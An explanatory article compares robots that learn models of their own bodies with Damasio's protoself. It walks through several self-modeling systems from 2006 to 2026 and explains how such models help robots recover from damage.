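# Robots that learn models of their own bodies, compared with Damasio's protoself

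## What is being compared?

A body self-model is a model a robot learns from its own data to predict where its body parts are, or how they will move for given motor commands. Engineers have built robots that learn such models from cameras, tilt sensors and records of their motor commands, and some of these robots have used the models to keep working after damage. Their makers sometimes call this self-awareness. The protoself is the lowest layer of self in neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory. He defines it as a moment-by-moment neural map of the state of the organism. Described this briefly, the two sound alike, since each keeps track of the body of the system it is part of.

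A robot's model of its body and the protoself can cover very different things. A battery-powered robot arm might have a correct model of its own shape, which gives the gripper's position for any setting of the joints. The model doesn't include the battery's charge or the motors' temperature, though the arm may well have separate sensors for both. A person with a fever gets little information about the shape of their body while lying in a dark room, because they can't see it and their limbs aren't moving. But they constantly feel what is happening inside it, such as heat, thirst, a pounding heart and a queasy stomach. They still have a rough sense of where their legs are, so the two cases are not exact opposites, but almost everything changing in the feverish body is of a kind that the arm's model leaves out.

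### Three kinds of sensing

The usual terms for this contrast go back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who in 1906 sorted an animal's receptors by where their stimuli come from (Ceunen, Vlaeyen and Van Diest, 2016, *On the Origin of Interoception*).

- Exteroception is sensing the outside world, including the visible surface of one's own body. A person sees a hand lying on the table; a robot's camera films the robot's arm.
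- Proprioception is sensing the position and movement of one's own limbs from within. A person with closed eyes can tell how far an elbow bends, thanks to receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints. A robot gets the same information from joint encoders, small sensors that measure the angle of each joint.
- Interoception is sensing the body's internal condition. A person feels thirst or shortness of breath; the nearest thing in a robot would be a reading of battery charge or motor temperature.

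Tilt sensors don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Their closest human counterpart is the vestibular system of the inner ear, part of which responds to gravity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) explains. This system is closer to proprioception than to interoception because it provides information about posture and balance.

People can sense the same body part through more than one channel, and the channel affects how easily they can mistake whose body it is. The encyclopedia retells a story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who stepped onto a bus and noticed a man who looked like a shabby pedagogue, not realizing that he was looking at himself in a mirror. People can hardly make that mistake about legs they feel to be crossed, because the nerves that carry the feeling run to only one body. Camera footage of a robot leaves room for Mach's mistake,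 because nothing in the picture marks the arm as the robot's own.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as interoception. Sherrington used the word only for perception of the internal organs and classed temperature and pain as exteroceptive. Many current authors include both, and some, such as Ceunen and colleagues, use the word for any perception of the body's state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* lists three definitions from the literature: information exclusively about one's own body, information about the inside of the body rather than its surface, and information that plays a role in internal regulation.

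The choice of definition may seem like a matter of terminology for humans, but for robots it could decide the comparison in advance. A joint encoder sits inside the robot's body and measures only that body, so under either of the first two definitions practically every industrial arm already has interoception. Those definitions seem too broad. The definition based on regulation preserves the distinction between posture and condition, which Damasio's theory needs. Under this definition, an encoder is proprioceptive and a motor thermometer is interoceptive, provided that something in the robot acts to keep the temperature within bounds.

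### Body schema and body image

The body schema is the brain's working map of posture and limb layout. It guides movement, usually without the person noticing. The brain needs this standing map, as well as signals from the joints, to guide a hand to a cup in the dark. The neurologists Head and Holmes gave the first systematic account of the body schema in *Sensory Disturbances from Cerebral Lesions* (1911).

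Head and Holmes examined patients with damage to the cerebral cortex. In one test, they let the patient see where the affected arm lay, asked the patient to close both eyes, and then moved the arm. Most patients who had lost the sense of posture went on picturing the hand in its old place. Because these patients could still picture the hand but could not recognise its new position, Head and Holmes concluded that the mental picture could not be the standard against which the brain measures posture. They proposed that the standard is instead a "postural model of ourselves which constantly changes", which they called a schema. The schema works outside the centre of attention, and only the finished result reaches consciousness, much as a taximeter shows a distance already converted into shillings and pence.

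They also proposed a separate schema for the surface of the skin, because one patient could always identify the spot they touched but could not tell where the hand was. They thought schemata expand to include tools, or even the feather in a woman's hat.

For decades, many writers used "body image" and "body schema" interchangeably. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued for keeping them apart, and Schroeder (2006) explains the distinction in a review of Gallagher's *How the Body Shapes the Mind*. The body image consists of a person's perceptions, beliefs and attitudes about their own body, such as a belief that their nose is too long. The body schema consists of sensory and motor capacities that operate without awareness. People use it when they shape their fingers to pick up a pencil, or tighten their back muscles during a handshake to avoid toppling forward.

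Some evidence that the two can separate comes from the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a participant's real hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber hand. Many participants then report that the rubber hand feels like part of their body, and they misjudge where the real one is. Yet when they reach for the real hand, or use it, the movement can be accurate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2009 experiment with this result, but also a 2010 experiment in which the illusion did affect action under certain conditions, so the separation seems to be real but incomplete.

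It is not obvious whether a robot has a body schema or a body image. Its model guides movement, as a body schema does. But Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, compares the standard robot model to an extreme body image, because it is an explicit, accurate description that engineers produce from the outside. A model that a robot learns from its own data may fall elsewhere on the scale between schema and image. More fundamentally, Gallagher holds that the schema is a sensorimotor function, not a representation. If he is right, a model that could be printed as a table of limb lengths would not count as a body schema, however well it guided the robot's arm.

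### Geometry and condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy minimally defines a model of the body as an internal structure that has the function of tracking the body's state, can get this state wrong, and can operate apart from the body. The last condition makes a model useful for planning, because a robot can compute where its hand would end up before any motor turns.

Robot body models deal above all in kinematics, the geometry of movement: which joint angles put which body part where. A flat arm with two segments is enough to show the principle. Let the upper arm have length a and the forearm length b. Let the upper arm make an angle α with the horizontal, and let the elbow add a further angle β. The hand is then at

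x = a cos α + b cos(α + β)

y = a sin α + b sin(α + β)

With a = 30 cm, b = 20 cm, a level upper arm (α = 0°) and an elbow at a right angle (β = 90°), the hand is 30 cm out and 20 cm up. The lengths are the lasting part of the model. The angles change from moment to moment and come from the encoders, which is why Hoffmann calls them the robot's "proprioception", in quotation marks.

Real robots need the same calculation in three dimensions. Hoffmann's example is the iCub, a humanoid robot with roughly the proportions of a four-year-old child. Two lengths and two angles describe each link of its body, and one of the angles varies as the joint turns. Each link is related to the next by a matrix, and multiplying these matrices together gives the position of the hand relative to the torso. Engineers call this calculation forward kinematics. Inverse kinematics is the search for joint angles that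 put the hand in a desired position. It is harder because the iCub has seven joints in each arm and three in the torso, so many different postures put the hand in the same place. Dynamics also covers the forces that a movement requires.

Kinematics has no term for heat or charge, and no built-in standard of better or worse. An elbow at 40 degrees is no healthier than one at 70, and one angle is better than another only for some task the arm has to do.

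The body's interior is different on both counts. The internal milieu is the chemical environment inside an organism, made up of the fluids that surround its cells and the water, salts, sugar and oxygen in them. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps internal conditions within the narrow limits the organism needs to live. The body measures these conditions through interoception. The article *Immunoception* lists pressure, temperature, the stretching of internal organs, and levels of nutrients, gases and toxins among the things that internal receptors detect. When the body runs short of water, the person becomes thirsty and drinks, which reduces the shortage. These quantities have better and worse values whatever task the person is doing; for example, a core temperature of 37 °C is fine, but one of 43 °C can kill.

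### Damasio's layers and the question

In Damasio's theory, the self has three layers. The protoself maps the state of the organism from moment to moment. The core self arises when the brain represents how an object, such as a face or a melody, is changing the protoself. The autobiographical self develops as the brain relates memories and expectations to the core self.

A robot's learned model of its own body differs from Damasio's protoself in content, in the channel that supplies its input and in use, and these differences can vary independently. We therefore can't determine whether the robot has a protoself, part of one, or something else described in the same words just by noting that both are models of the body they belong to, or that one consists of neurons and the other of software.

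The robot's model represents its body's geometry and movement, while the protoself represents the condition of a living body. The robot's model draws on exteroception, proprioception and the record of motor commands, whereas much of what reaches the protoself comes through interoception. But the channel doesn't determine the content, because exteroception can also provide information about a body's internal state. A person can learn of a fever by reading a thermometer, and an engineer could point a heat-sensitive camera at a robot's motors.

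The robot's model is used to plan movements towards a goal that someone has set. The protoself is involved in keeping the organism alive, and Damasio also gives it a role in a person's sense of continuous being. In *Mental self*, Damasio (2003) points out that the parts of the brain that map the body "can map nothing but the body", whatever the person is seeing or hearing, and suggests that this constancy is the source of that sense. A robot's body model has the same constancy in principle, because it only ever represents one body.

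Calling both Damasio's maps and robots' models "models of the self" also hides a difference between them. Damasio treats "image", "map" and "neural pattern" as nearly interchangeable in a passage on word choice, *Damasios Terms* (2013). A map in this sense tracks the body's present state. Engineers judge a robot's model by its predictions, including predictions about movements the robot has not yet made.

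The robot maps its shape, while the protoself maps mainly the body's interior but also some of its physical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the "proto-self" (the 1999 spelling) among accounts that put interoception at the core of self-awareness. But Damasio's 1999 definition, reproduced in Seba Health's *Proto Self*, refers to "the state of the physical structure of the organism in its many dimensions", and the 2003 essay mentions the organism's structure and its internal state together. In a 2010 formulation, quoted in *Core-self and affective-self*, the protoself represents the most stable aspects of the organism's physical structure together with its "sensory portals", such as the eyes and ears. The bones, joints and voluntary muscles, which Damasio calls the musculoskeletal frame, therefore have a place in the protoself, though one secondary to the interior. A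 robot's model of its limbs could correspond to that part of the protoself's map, even if to no other part.

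## How does a robot learn a model of its own body?

Most robots do not learn their own kinematics. Engineers measure the links and joints and write the geometry into a file that the robot's software reads. A robot with a body self-model learns this geometry from its own movements instead. It sends commands to its motors, records the sensor readings, and adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

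In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared learning with a self-model to learning directly, without one. The self-model helped more when a robot had more degrees of freedom, roughly the number of joints it can move independently (R² = 0.90).

The methods differ a lot in how much the engineers tell the robot beforehand. Descriptions such as "from scratch" often leave this unclear, so it's worth checking what each system was given.

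### Inferring a body from its tilt

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, presented a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, eight joint-angle sensors and two tilt sensors. It had no camera. The joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles, so the robot had to infer its structure from how its main body tilted when the legs moved.

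Each candidate model was a simulated robot. The engineers supplied the simulation and the number of limbs, and the search covered any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees. The robot had to find out which part was attached to which. It did so in a cycle:

1. The robot performs a random action and records the tilt.
2. A stochastic search produces 15 candidate bodies that fit the records so far.
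3. The program looks for an action on which the 15 candidates disagree most about the tilt that will follow.
4. The robot performs that action, and the cycle returns to step 2 with one more record.

After 16 cycles the robot keeps the most accurate candidate.

Step 3 matters most. Suppose one candidate model has a lower leg attached to an upper leg, while another has the same piece attached directly to the trunk. A movement can help the robot choose between them only if they predict different tilts, because then the measured tilt will count against at least one of them.

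The engineers compared this method with two baselines that used the same number of physical actions and about the same amount of computing (roughly 250,000 simulations per run). In one, the robot performed 16 random actions and then fitted its models to all the data at once. In the other, it alternated between acting and modelling, but still chose its actions at random. They ran each method 30 times.

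| Method | Runs that found the correct structure | Mean model error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random actions, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm |
| Random actions alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm |
| Actions chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm |

A gap between 8 and 13 successes in 30 could easily be due to chance. The difference in mean error is more convincing because it is large compared with the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 cm). Alternating between acting and modelling made no difference by itself, so the gain seems to come from the choice of actions. Even the best method got the structure wrong in more than half its runs.

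The robot has no correct answer to check against, so it can't tell directly whether a run has succeeded. The engineers used disagreement among the candidates as a partial substitute, because the best model tended to be less accurate when the candidates still disagreed at the end of a run (a moderate correlation of 0.425). They picked the run with the most agreement, and its model was good enough for walking. When they optimised 30 gaits inside the model and ran them on the physical robot, it tended to move forward, whereas 30 random behaviours showed no such trend. The distances did not match the predictions exactly, and the engineers attributed the difference in one gait mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot can tip either way.

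No sensor on this robot measured how far it travelled, but the model could still predict distance because the candidates were complete physical simulations, in which a body moves when it pushes against the ground. The engineers gave this as a reason for not using a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples. A network trained on tilt data could have predicted only tilt. People can also check a simulated body by looking at it.

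### Predicting where the gripper goes

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where he and Robert Kwiatkowski dropped the simulated bodies in 2019. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the university's announcement, describes the procedure. A robot arm with four degrees of freedom moved at random, which roboticists call motor babbling, and collected about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training on these data, a neural network matched the physical arm to within about four centimetres.

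An error of four centimetres can be acceptable if something corrects it along the way. Kwiatkowski and Lipson tested this by having the arm pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps (closed loop), but only 44% of the time when it relied on the model alone (open loop). The arm also wrote text with a marker.

Evarts writes that the robot started with no knowledge of physics, geometry or motor dynamics, and had no idea whether it was "a spider, a snake, an arm". The first claim fairly describes the network, which contained no equations for links or joints. The second is misleading, because the trained model didn't determine which of these it was either. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), a later preprint from the same laboratory, points out that the 2019 model predicted only the position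 of the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. A snake and a jointed arm could put their tips in the same place. The arm relied much less on built-in assumptions than the 2006 robot, which learned a crude structure for its whole body, but it learned only how one point on its body behaved.

A robot that models only the tip of its arm can pick things up in an empty space, but if there is a shelf in the way, its elbow might hit the shelf even when the gripper passes safely.

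### Which points in space does the body fill?

*Fully body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2022), the published version of that preprint, deals with this by changing what the model predicts. The network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and predicts whether the body would occupy that point at those angles. To find out whether the elbow will hit a shelf, the robot's planner queries the network about the points that make up the shelf.

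More exactly, the network computes a signed distance

s = f(x, q)

where x is the point (three coordinates) and q is the list of joint angles. The value s is zero on the surface of the body, positive outside and negative inside. With the joints held fixed, all the points where s = 0 make up the robot's skin in that posture. Changing q moves the skin.

The training data came from five depth cameras around the arm. A depth camera records how far away each pixel is, so software can combine the five views into a cloud of points on the robot's surface. The encoders supplied the joint angles for each cloud. Training then adjusted the network to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly it fits. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

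L = Σ(all points) | ‖∇f‖ − 1 | + Σ(surface points) ( |f| + 1 − ∇f · n ) + Σ(other points) exp(−k|f|)

Here ∇f is the direction in which f increases fastest as the point x moves, n is the direction straight out of the surface, and k is a large constant. The first term makes f behave like a distance, so a step of one centimetre directly away from the body should raise f by one centimetre. The second makes f zero at the surface points recorded by the cameras, and makes it increase outwards there. Without the third term, the network could return values near zero in empty space, and the model would then show body surface where there is none.

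The cameras don't give the network the positions of the joints or the lengths of the links, so it has to learn the effect of each joint angle from examples. The engineers still supplied calibrated cameras, accurate joint angles, and a way to separate the robot from everything else. Because the kinematics is spread through the network's parameters, nobody can read off the length of the forearm. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), Lipson says that when the team managed to visualise the model, they saw a gently flickering cloud that surrounded the robot and followed it as it moved.

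Chen and colleagues report an error of about 1% of the workspace, which would be about a centimetre if the workspace were a metre across. This looks better than the 2019 result, but it measures error over the robot's whole surface, while the 2019 figure measures error at a single point.

According to the university's announcement, learning finished after about three hours, but the preprint's figures add up to nearly two days. The physical robot recorded 7,888 poses at about eight seconds each, which comes to roughly 17.5 hours, and training took about another day. The three hours may refer to only part of the process. The difference matters for a robot that needs a new model in the middle of a job.

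### Three dimensions from one camera

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version February 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one fixed colour camera, rather than five calibrated depth cameras. The camera was a metre away from a small arm with four joints. It recorded no depth for training, so the network had to work out the robot's three-dimensional shape from flat images, without any measured points on the arm's surface.

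The robot uses its own movement in place of extra cameras. When the base of the arm turns, the fixed camera views the upper parts from a new side, as if the camera had moved around a still arm. One silhouette shows only that the arm is somewhere along a line of sight, not how far away it is. Silhouettes from several sides narrow this down, because a point belongs to the body only if it falls inside the outline in every view.

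The first two joints do this turning, and the engineers wrote their effect into the model by hand. For a point x and joint angles q₁ to q₄, the software first computes where the point would be if the first two joints had not moved:

x′ = (R_pitch(q₂) R_yaw(q₁))⁻¹ x

R_yaw and R_pitch are matrices for turning sideways and tilting up or down. Three networks take over from there. A coordinates encoder C processes x′, a kinematic encoder K processes the two remaining joint angles, and a predictive module P combines the results:

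(d, v) = P( C(x′), K(q₃, q₄) )

The density d indicates whether the robot fills the point, and the visibility v indicates whether the camera can see it. To produce an image, the software follows a ray from the camera through each pixel, queries 64 points along the ray, and adds up d × v. The loss is the average squared difference between this image and the real silhouette. When a pixel is wrong, training changes the densities and visibilities along its ray, so errors in the two-dimensional image are used to correct the three-dimensional model.

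A ray through a thick part of the arm passes more occupied points than a ray through a thin part, but a silhouette pixel is either on or off. Hu and colleagues tried two standard rendering formulas without a separate visibility output, and both produced entirely black images. Even their own network tended to settle on black, because most of each picture is background and an empty picture is mostly right. They restarted training whenever this happened, and concentrated on the middle of the image for the first 200 steps.

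The data consisted of 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, each paired with joint angles from the encoders. The engineers used 10,000 for training and validation and 2,000 for testing. They painted the arm black and blue and put it in front of a plain background so that software could cut out the silhouette by colour. *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, Columbia Engineering's announcement of this work, describes the input as "just a short video clip". This understates the data, because there were thousands of frames and the arm had to come within half a degree of its target angles for each one.

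The abstract also claims that the method needs no kinematic priors, meaning knowledge of the joints supplied in advance. This is too strong, because the designers built in the rotations of two of the four joints. But the method worked on two arms whose third motors turned in different directions, so it can learn the part of the kinematics that the designers did not build in.

The finished model was useful for planning. Hu and colleagues trained it further on images of only the blue tip to produce a second model that predicted the end effector's position. Given a desired position, software could then adjust the joint angles step by step until the predicted position matched it. This solves the inverse kinematics without anyone writing down the arm's equations. The real arm followed a spiral this way. It also steered around obstacles, though the engineers had to supply the obstacles' positions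 and sizes.

Hu and colleagues tested this model by comparing its predicted silhouettes with real ones, and there is no figure for its accuracy in centimetres. The model did better than two simple alternatives, a random training image and the training image with the most similar joint angles. They acknowledge that testing a 3D model on 2D images is a compromise.

### Good images with the wrong joints

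Chen and Tan's *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (October 2026) made it clearer how serious this compromise is. It compares two models of the same simulated seven-joint arm that differ only in their joint axes, the lines around which the joints turn. The first model's axes were learned from images, and the second's were calculated from measured positions of the end effector. The models produced almost equally good images, with scores only 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image similarity. But the first model misplaced the end effector by an average of 34.19 mm, nearly 14 times as much as the second, which was off by 2.49 mm. When Chen and Tan changed the background from white to black, the first model got the better image score.

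Symmetry is part of the explanation. One link of this arm is almost a perfect cylinder, so the picture barely changes when it turns about its own axis. A network that learns from images therefore gets little evidence for modeling such a joint accurately.

A model's internal consistency doesn't reveal the problem either. Chen and Tan used software to search for joint angles that would put the end effector on a target. With both models, the predicted error was only about 0.03 mm. When the simulated arm carried out the solutions, it missed by an average of 2.28 mm with the better axes and 7.64 mm with the worse ones. The 0.03 mm residual measured how well the software had solved the model's equations, which could still describe a slightly different arm.

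This means that Hu and colleagues' silhouette scores can't establish that their model's kinematics is good, although it may be. The spiral demonstration shows only that the kinematics was good enough for one task.

Chen and Tan's own model is again one that an engineer can interpret. It represents the robot's appearance as many small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and assigns each blob to a rigid link. It computes how the links move with the same kind of matrix multiplication that gives the position of the iCub's hand, except that the joint axes come from data. To find an axis, the robot moves one joint and keeps the others still. The resulting motion of the end effector depends only on that joint's axis and angle, so the axis can be calculated directly. Engineers still have to specify which joint connects to which, and a person or a simulator has to provide a few measurements of the end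 effector's position and orientation.

On a real arm with six joints, those measurements came from an external camera and a printed marker. When the learned model predicted the end effector's position, its median error was 6.4 mm. The arm's nominal geometry, the kind of model most robots rely on, had a median error of 11.7 mm even after calibration. But the learned model was less accurate for reaching. On the 12 targets that the arm could reach with both models, the median miss was 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the nominal one. The learned model found usable joint angles for 14 of the 15 targets, two more than the nominal one, and feedback from the marker reduced its median error from 6.2 to 4.3 mm.

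### Robots without joint angles

All the learned models so far need a body with discrete joints, and the camera-based ones also need encoders to report the angles. A soft rubber finger has no joints to measure, and it bends along its whole length. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents a model that predicts how each visible point would move if the motor commands changed slightly. The model does not need the robot's posture, so it can also be used for bodies without joints.

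The two-segment arm from the kinematics example shows what this means. With the upper arm level and the elbow at a right angle, one more degree at the elbow moves the hand about 0.35 cm back towards the shoulder. One more degree at the shoulder moves it the same distance back and also 0.52 cm up. The elbow itself responds to the shoulder command but not to its own. A table of such sensitivities is called a Jacobian. An engineer would normally calculate it from the link lengths, but Li and colleagues train a network to estimate it for every point from a picture:

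δx = J(x, I) δu

Here I is the current camera image, δu is a small change in the motor commands, and δx is the resulting movement of point x. A Jacobian field describes how sensitive the movement of each point in space is to changes in the motor commands.

Training requires more equipment than later use. Twelve colour-and-depth cameras film the robot for two to three hours while it carries out random commands within limits a person has set. After each command, the robot settles, the cameras take pictures, and the command changes by a random amount. Standard software then measures how far each pixel has moved from one picture to the next.

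At each training step, the program picks two of the twelve cameras. The network reconstructs the robot's shape, colour and Jacobian field from the first camera's image. The program then uses these to predict what the second camera recorded, including how the pixels moved after the command. It uses errors in colour and depth to correct the shape, and errors in pixel movement to correct the Jacobian field. Because the second camera has a different view, the network can't just copy the first image and has to produce a three-dimensional reconstruction.

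After training, one ordinary camera is enough. The controller specifies where certain points should go and finds the command that would move them there, about 12 times a second. No one has to label which motor drives which finger, because in the Jacobian a point on the thumb has large sensitivities for the thumb's motors and near-zero ones for the others.

Li and colleagues tried this on four different machines, including an inflatable hand and a 3D-printed arm with loose joints. On a commercial robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom, the errors were below 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. This hand had precise joint sensors, but the researchers used them only to check the result. The printed arm came within 6 mm of its goals on average, although its predicted pixel movements were the least accurate of the four because of the play in its joints.

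The 2006 robot learned its shape without ever seeing itself, whereas these robots' models rely on exteroception and motor commands, with no proprioception. Anything the camera misses is therefore missing from the model too. Li and colleagues give the example of a walking robot filmed from outside. The camera may not show whether a foot is touching the ground, which determines whether a given leg command moves the body. They suggest adding touch sensors. The method also assumes that the robot moves slowly enough to have practically settled after each command.

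Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BendGS*, published in November 2026, take up a still more awkward kind of body. Continuum robots are flexible rods that bend along their whole length, for instance to pass through narrow spaces in surgery. Motors pull on tendons inside the rod, but friction, gravity and the previous shape all affect the result, so the same command doesn't always produce the same curve. BendGS therefore starts from the curve it can see. It fits an imaginary backbone, a chain of short segments, to the camera images, and a network predicts how each segment's bend will change:

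φ(next) = φ(now) + g(φ(now), Δa)

where φ is the list of bends and Δa is the change in the tendon commands. The engineers supply the length and thickness of the segments and assume that the rod neither stretches nor twists. Gaussians attached to the segments then show what the robot will look like.

In simulation this worked very well, with an error in tip position about a third of that of the next best method, the 2022 model by Chen and colleagues. On the real robot, BendGS again had the lowest tip error among the methods compared. A more revealing comparison is with a reference that uses the measured shape before each command as the prediction for the shape afterwards. BendGS was only slightly better than this reference on tip position (an error of 3.76 against 4.52), and it was worse on tip direction and on both measures of 3D shape. The reference had an advantage because it started from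 measurements while BendGS started from an estimate, and because each command moved the real robot only a little. Even so, the model seems to have learned only a little about how the real rod responds to its tendons.

The older models for jointed arms did much worse than this on the real rod, with tip errors of 35.8 for the 2022 model and 133.7 for Hu and colleagues' model. They predict a shape from the command alone, but the rod's shape also depends on what it did before.

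### What keeps changing after training

A robot can keep its body model up to date by tracking its posture or by revising what it has learned about its body's structure and responses, such as the lengths of its links.

All the camera-based models track posture, using fresh encoder readings in the models by Chen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Chen and Tan, and fresh images in Jacobian fields and BendGS. Revising the learned part of the model is much rarer. Only the 2006 robot had a cycle of modelling and testing that was meant to run continuously, whether the robot was moving or at rest. In the experiments, the cycle stopped after 16 actions and restarted if the sensor readings no longer matched expectations. The 2019, 2022 and 2023 networks don't change after training unless the robot collects new data and trains again, for example after damage. Jacobian fields can handle some physical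 changes without retraining, because the controller measures the result of each command and corrects for it. For example, a soft platform with 350 grams of added weight still came within 7.3 mm of its target.

None of the sensors in these systems directly measures heat, battery charge or wear. Hu and colleagues suggest adding sensors for joint torque or motor current, but the purpose would be to predict how a flexible body moves under load. The result would still be a model of the body's shape, with an extra source of evidence.

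| System | Sensors for learning | Supplied in advance | Data | Output | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Two tilt sensors; joint sensors only as a check | Physical simulation, eight limbs in a flat arrangement | 16 actions | Simulated body | Cycle can continue; restarts after a surprise |
| Kwiatkowski and Lipson's arm, 2019 | Records of random arm movements | No equations for links or joints | About 1,000 trajectories of 100 points | End effector position | Frozen until retraining |
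| Chen and colleagues | Five depth cameras, encoders | Camera calibration | 7,888 real poses | Signed distance from any point to the body | Frozen until retraining |
| Hu and colleagues | One colour camera, encoders | Rotations of the first two joints, camera position, painted arm | 10,000 images for training and validation | Density and visibility of any point | Frozen until further training |
| Li and colleagues | 12 colour-and-depth cameras; one colour camera in use | Camera calibration, safe command ranges, slow movement | 2–3 hours of video | Shape, and movement of each point per change in command | Frozen, but takes in each new image |
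| Chen and Tan, real arm | Colour camera, encoders, external marker measurements | Which joint connects to which, camera calibration | 146 training images in the multi-pose set, plus other images and a few marker poses | Joint axes, link positions and images | Fixed axes, fresh joint angles |
| Lee and colleagues, real robot | Four colour-and-depth cameras | Segment sizes, no stretching or twisting | 35 training sequences of 100 commands | Next shape, image and tip direction | Frozen, but fits the backbone to each new view |

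## How does the learned model help a robot after damage?

Damage such as a bent link or a missing foot makes a robot's body model wrong. Recovery then has three stages:

1. The prediction error rises above its usual level.
2. The robot searches for a different model, or retrains the old one on new data, until the predictions fit again.
3. Planning software looks for new movements in the corrected model.

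The third stage saves the most time because the damaged robot looks for a new way to walk in simulation, where failed attempts use only computing time. Trying gaits on the floor is slow and risky. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) mentions a four-legged robot with a broken leg that needed about 670 physical trials over two hours.

The first stage, detecting the damage, depends on how accurate the model was before the damage. The 2019 arm's model was off by about four centimetres when the arm was intact, so a slight bend that moved the gripper by two centimetres would be hard to tell from the model's ordinary error.

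### A broken forearm

The two-segment arm from the kinematics example shows why the second stage can be difficult. Its upper arm is 30 cm long and its forearm is 20 cm. With the shoulder at 30° and the elbow at 40°, the model predicts that the hand is at (32.8, 33.8) cm. If the forearm breaks and only 12 cm remains, the encoders still read 30° and 40°, but a camera shows the end of the arm at (30.1, 26.3) cm, 8 cm from the prediction.

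The robot now has evidence that something is wrong, but the evidence doesn't identify the fault. The end of the arm would be in the same place if the forearm were intact but the zero points of both joints had shifted, so that the shoulder was really at 12.1° (a shift of about 18°) and the elbow at 75.7° (a shift of 35.7° the other way). An exact fit is expected here because two unknown shifts are enough to match two measured coordinates.

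Some further movements would not help. If the robot turns only its shoulder, the rest of the arm swings round as one rigid piece, and both explanations predict the same path for the hand. Straightening the elbow does separate them. With a short forearm, the hand should be 30 + 12 = 42 cm from the shoulder. With shifted joints, the elbow would still have a bend of 35.7° when the encoder read zero, and the distance would be

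√(30² + 20² + 2 · 30 · 20 · cos 35.7°) ≈ 47.7 cm

A measurement of 42 cm therefore counts strongly against the shifted joints. The 2006 robot automated this kind of choice.

Seeing more of the body also helps. If the camera could locate the elbow, one observation in the first posture would be enough to tell a broken forearm from shifted joints, because the elbow would be at (26.0, 15.0) with a broken forearm but at (29.3, 6.3) with shifted joints.

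With the corrected length, the robot can plan again. For the point (20, 30), the old model gives a shoulder angle of 22.6° and an elbow angle of 90°, and the broken arm would miss by 8 cm. The corrected model gives 38.2° and 69.2°, which puts the end of the stump on the target. The hand's original position at (32.8, 33.8) is 47.1 cm from the shoulder, so the planner can now reject it as out of reach before the robot moves.

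### Trials with damaged robots

In the 2006 experiment, the engineers removed the lower part of one of the four-legged robot's legs. The robot then searched for a new model of its body, starting from its best model of the intact one. The search kept the arrangement of the limbs and changed only their sizes, which made the problem much easier than learning the body the first time. As a result, the new model could represent a short leg but not a seized joint.

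The engineers again ran each of the three methods 30 times. The remaining part of the leg was 9.7 cm long. The robot's estimate of this length was off by 2.17 cm on average when it chose actions on which its models disagreed, and by 4.55 and 5.60 cm with the two methods that used random actions. The choice of actions made a bigger relative difference than it had before the damage. The engineers report that new gaits planned in a corrected model kept the robot moving forward, but they don't give a speed to compare with the intact robot's. The original publication lists two tilt sensors, but according to Koos and colleagues, an external camera recorded the body's orientation. If the camera supplied the data, the robot had cleaner readings than it might get on its own.

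The engineers replaced one part of the 2019 arm with a 3D-printed piece that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The arm detected the change, moved at random to collect new data and retrained its network. Evarts writes that it went back to picking up and placing objects "with little loss of performance". Her announcement gives no success rate for the deformed arm, so it's hard to tell how much performance it lost.

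Engineers also used the 2022 camera-based model to try to identify what had happened to the robot. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* describes two tests. In one, the engineers unplugged the data cable of the second-to-last motor, which left that joint stuck at 90°. In the other, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. Both changes clearly increased the prediction error.

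To tell the dead motor from the stick, the software ran the model backwards. It searched at random for the joint angles that would best explain the body shape the cameras saw, and compared these angles with the commands. With the dead motor, the search kept finding about 90° at one joint whatever the command was. With the stick, all the inferred angles agreed with the commands, so the software classified the damage as a change in the body's shape. This works because the cameras record the whole arm, which helps for the same reason that seeing the elbow helps in the two-segment example.

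According to the preprint, one 3D observation is enough for this. One observation can show that a joint doesn't match its command, but it takes several to show that the joint is always stuck at the same angle. The software also chose between only two kinds of change, and the engineers left combinations of the two for later work. Knowing which motor had failed would still help a person repairing the robot.

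Retraining needed only 50 new examples, instead of thousands, and took about eight minutes. If the eight minutes cover only computing, collecting the examples at about eight seconds each would add nearly seven minutes. The engineers then checked that the predicted shape matched the altered arm. They did not report having the arm repeat its reaching tasks.

The stick extended the arm's reach, as a tool would, rather than damaging it, but it still raised the prediction error, just as the dead motor did. The error measures how far the body differs from the model, so it doesn't show whether a change is an injury or an improvement.

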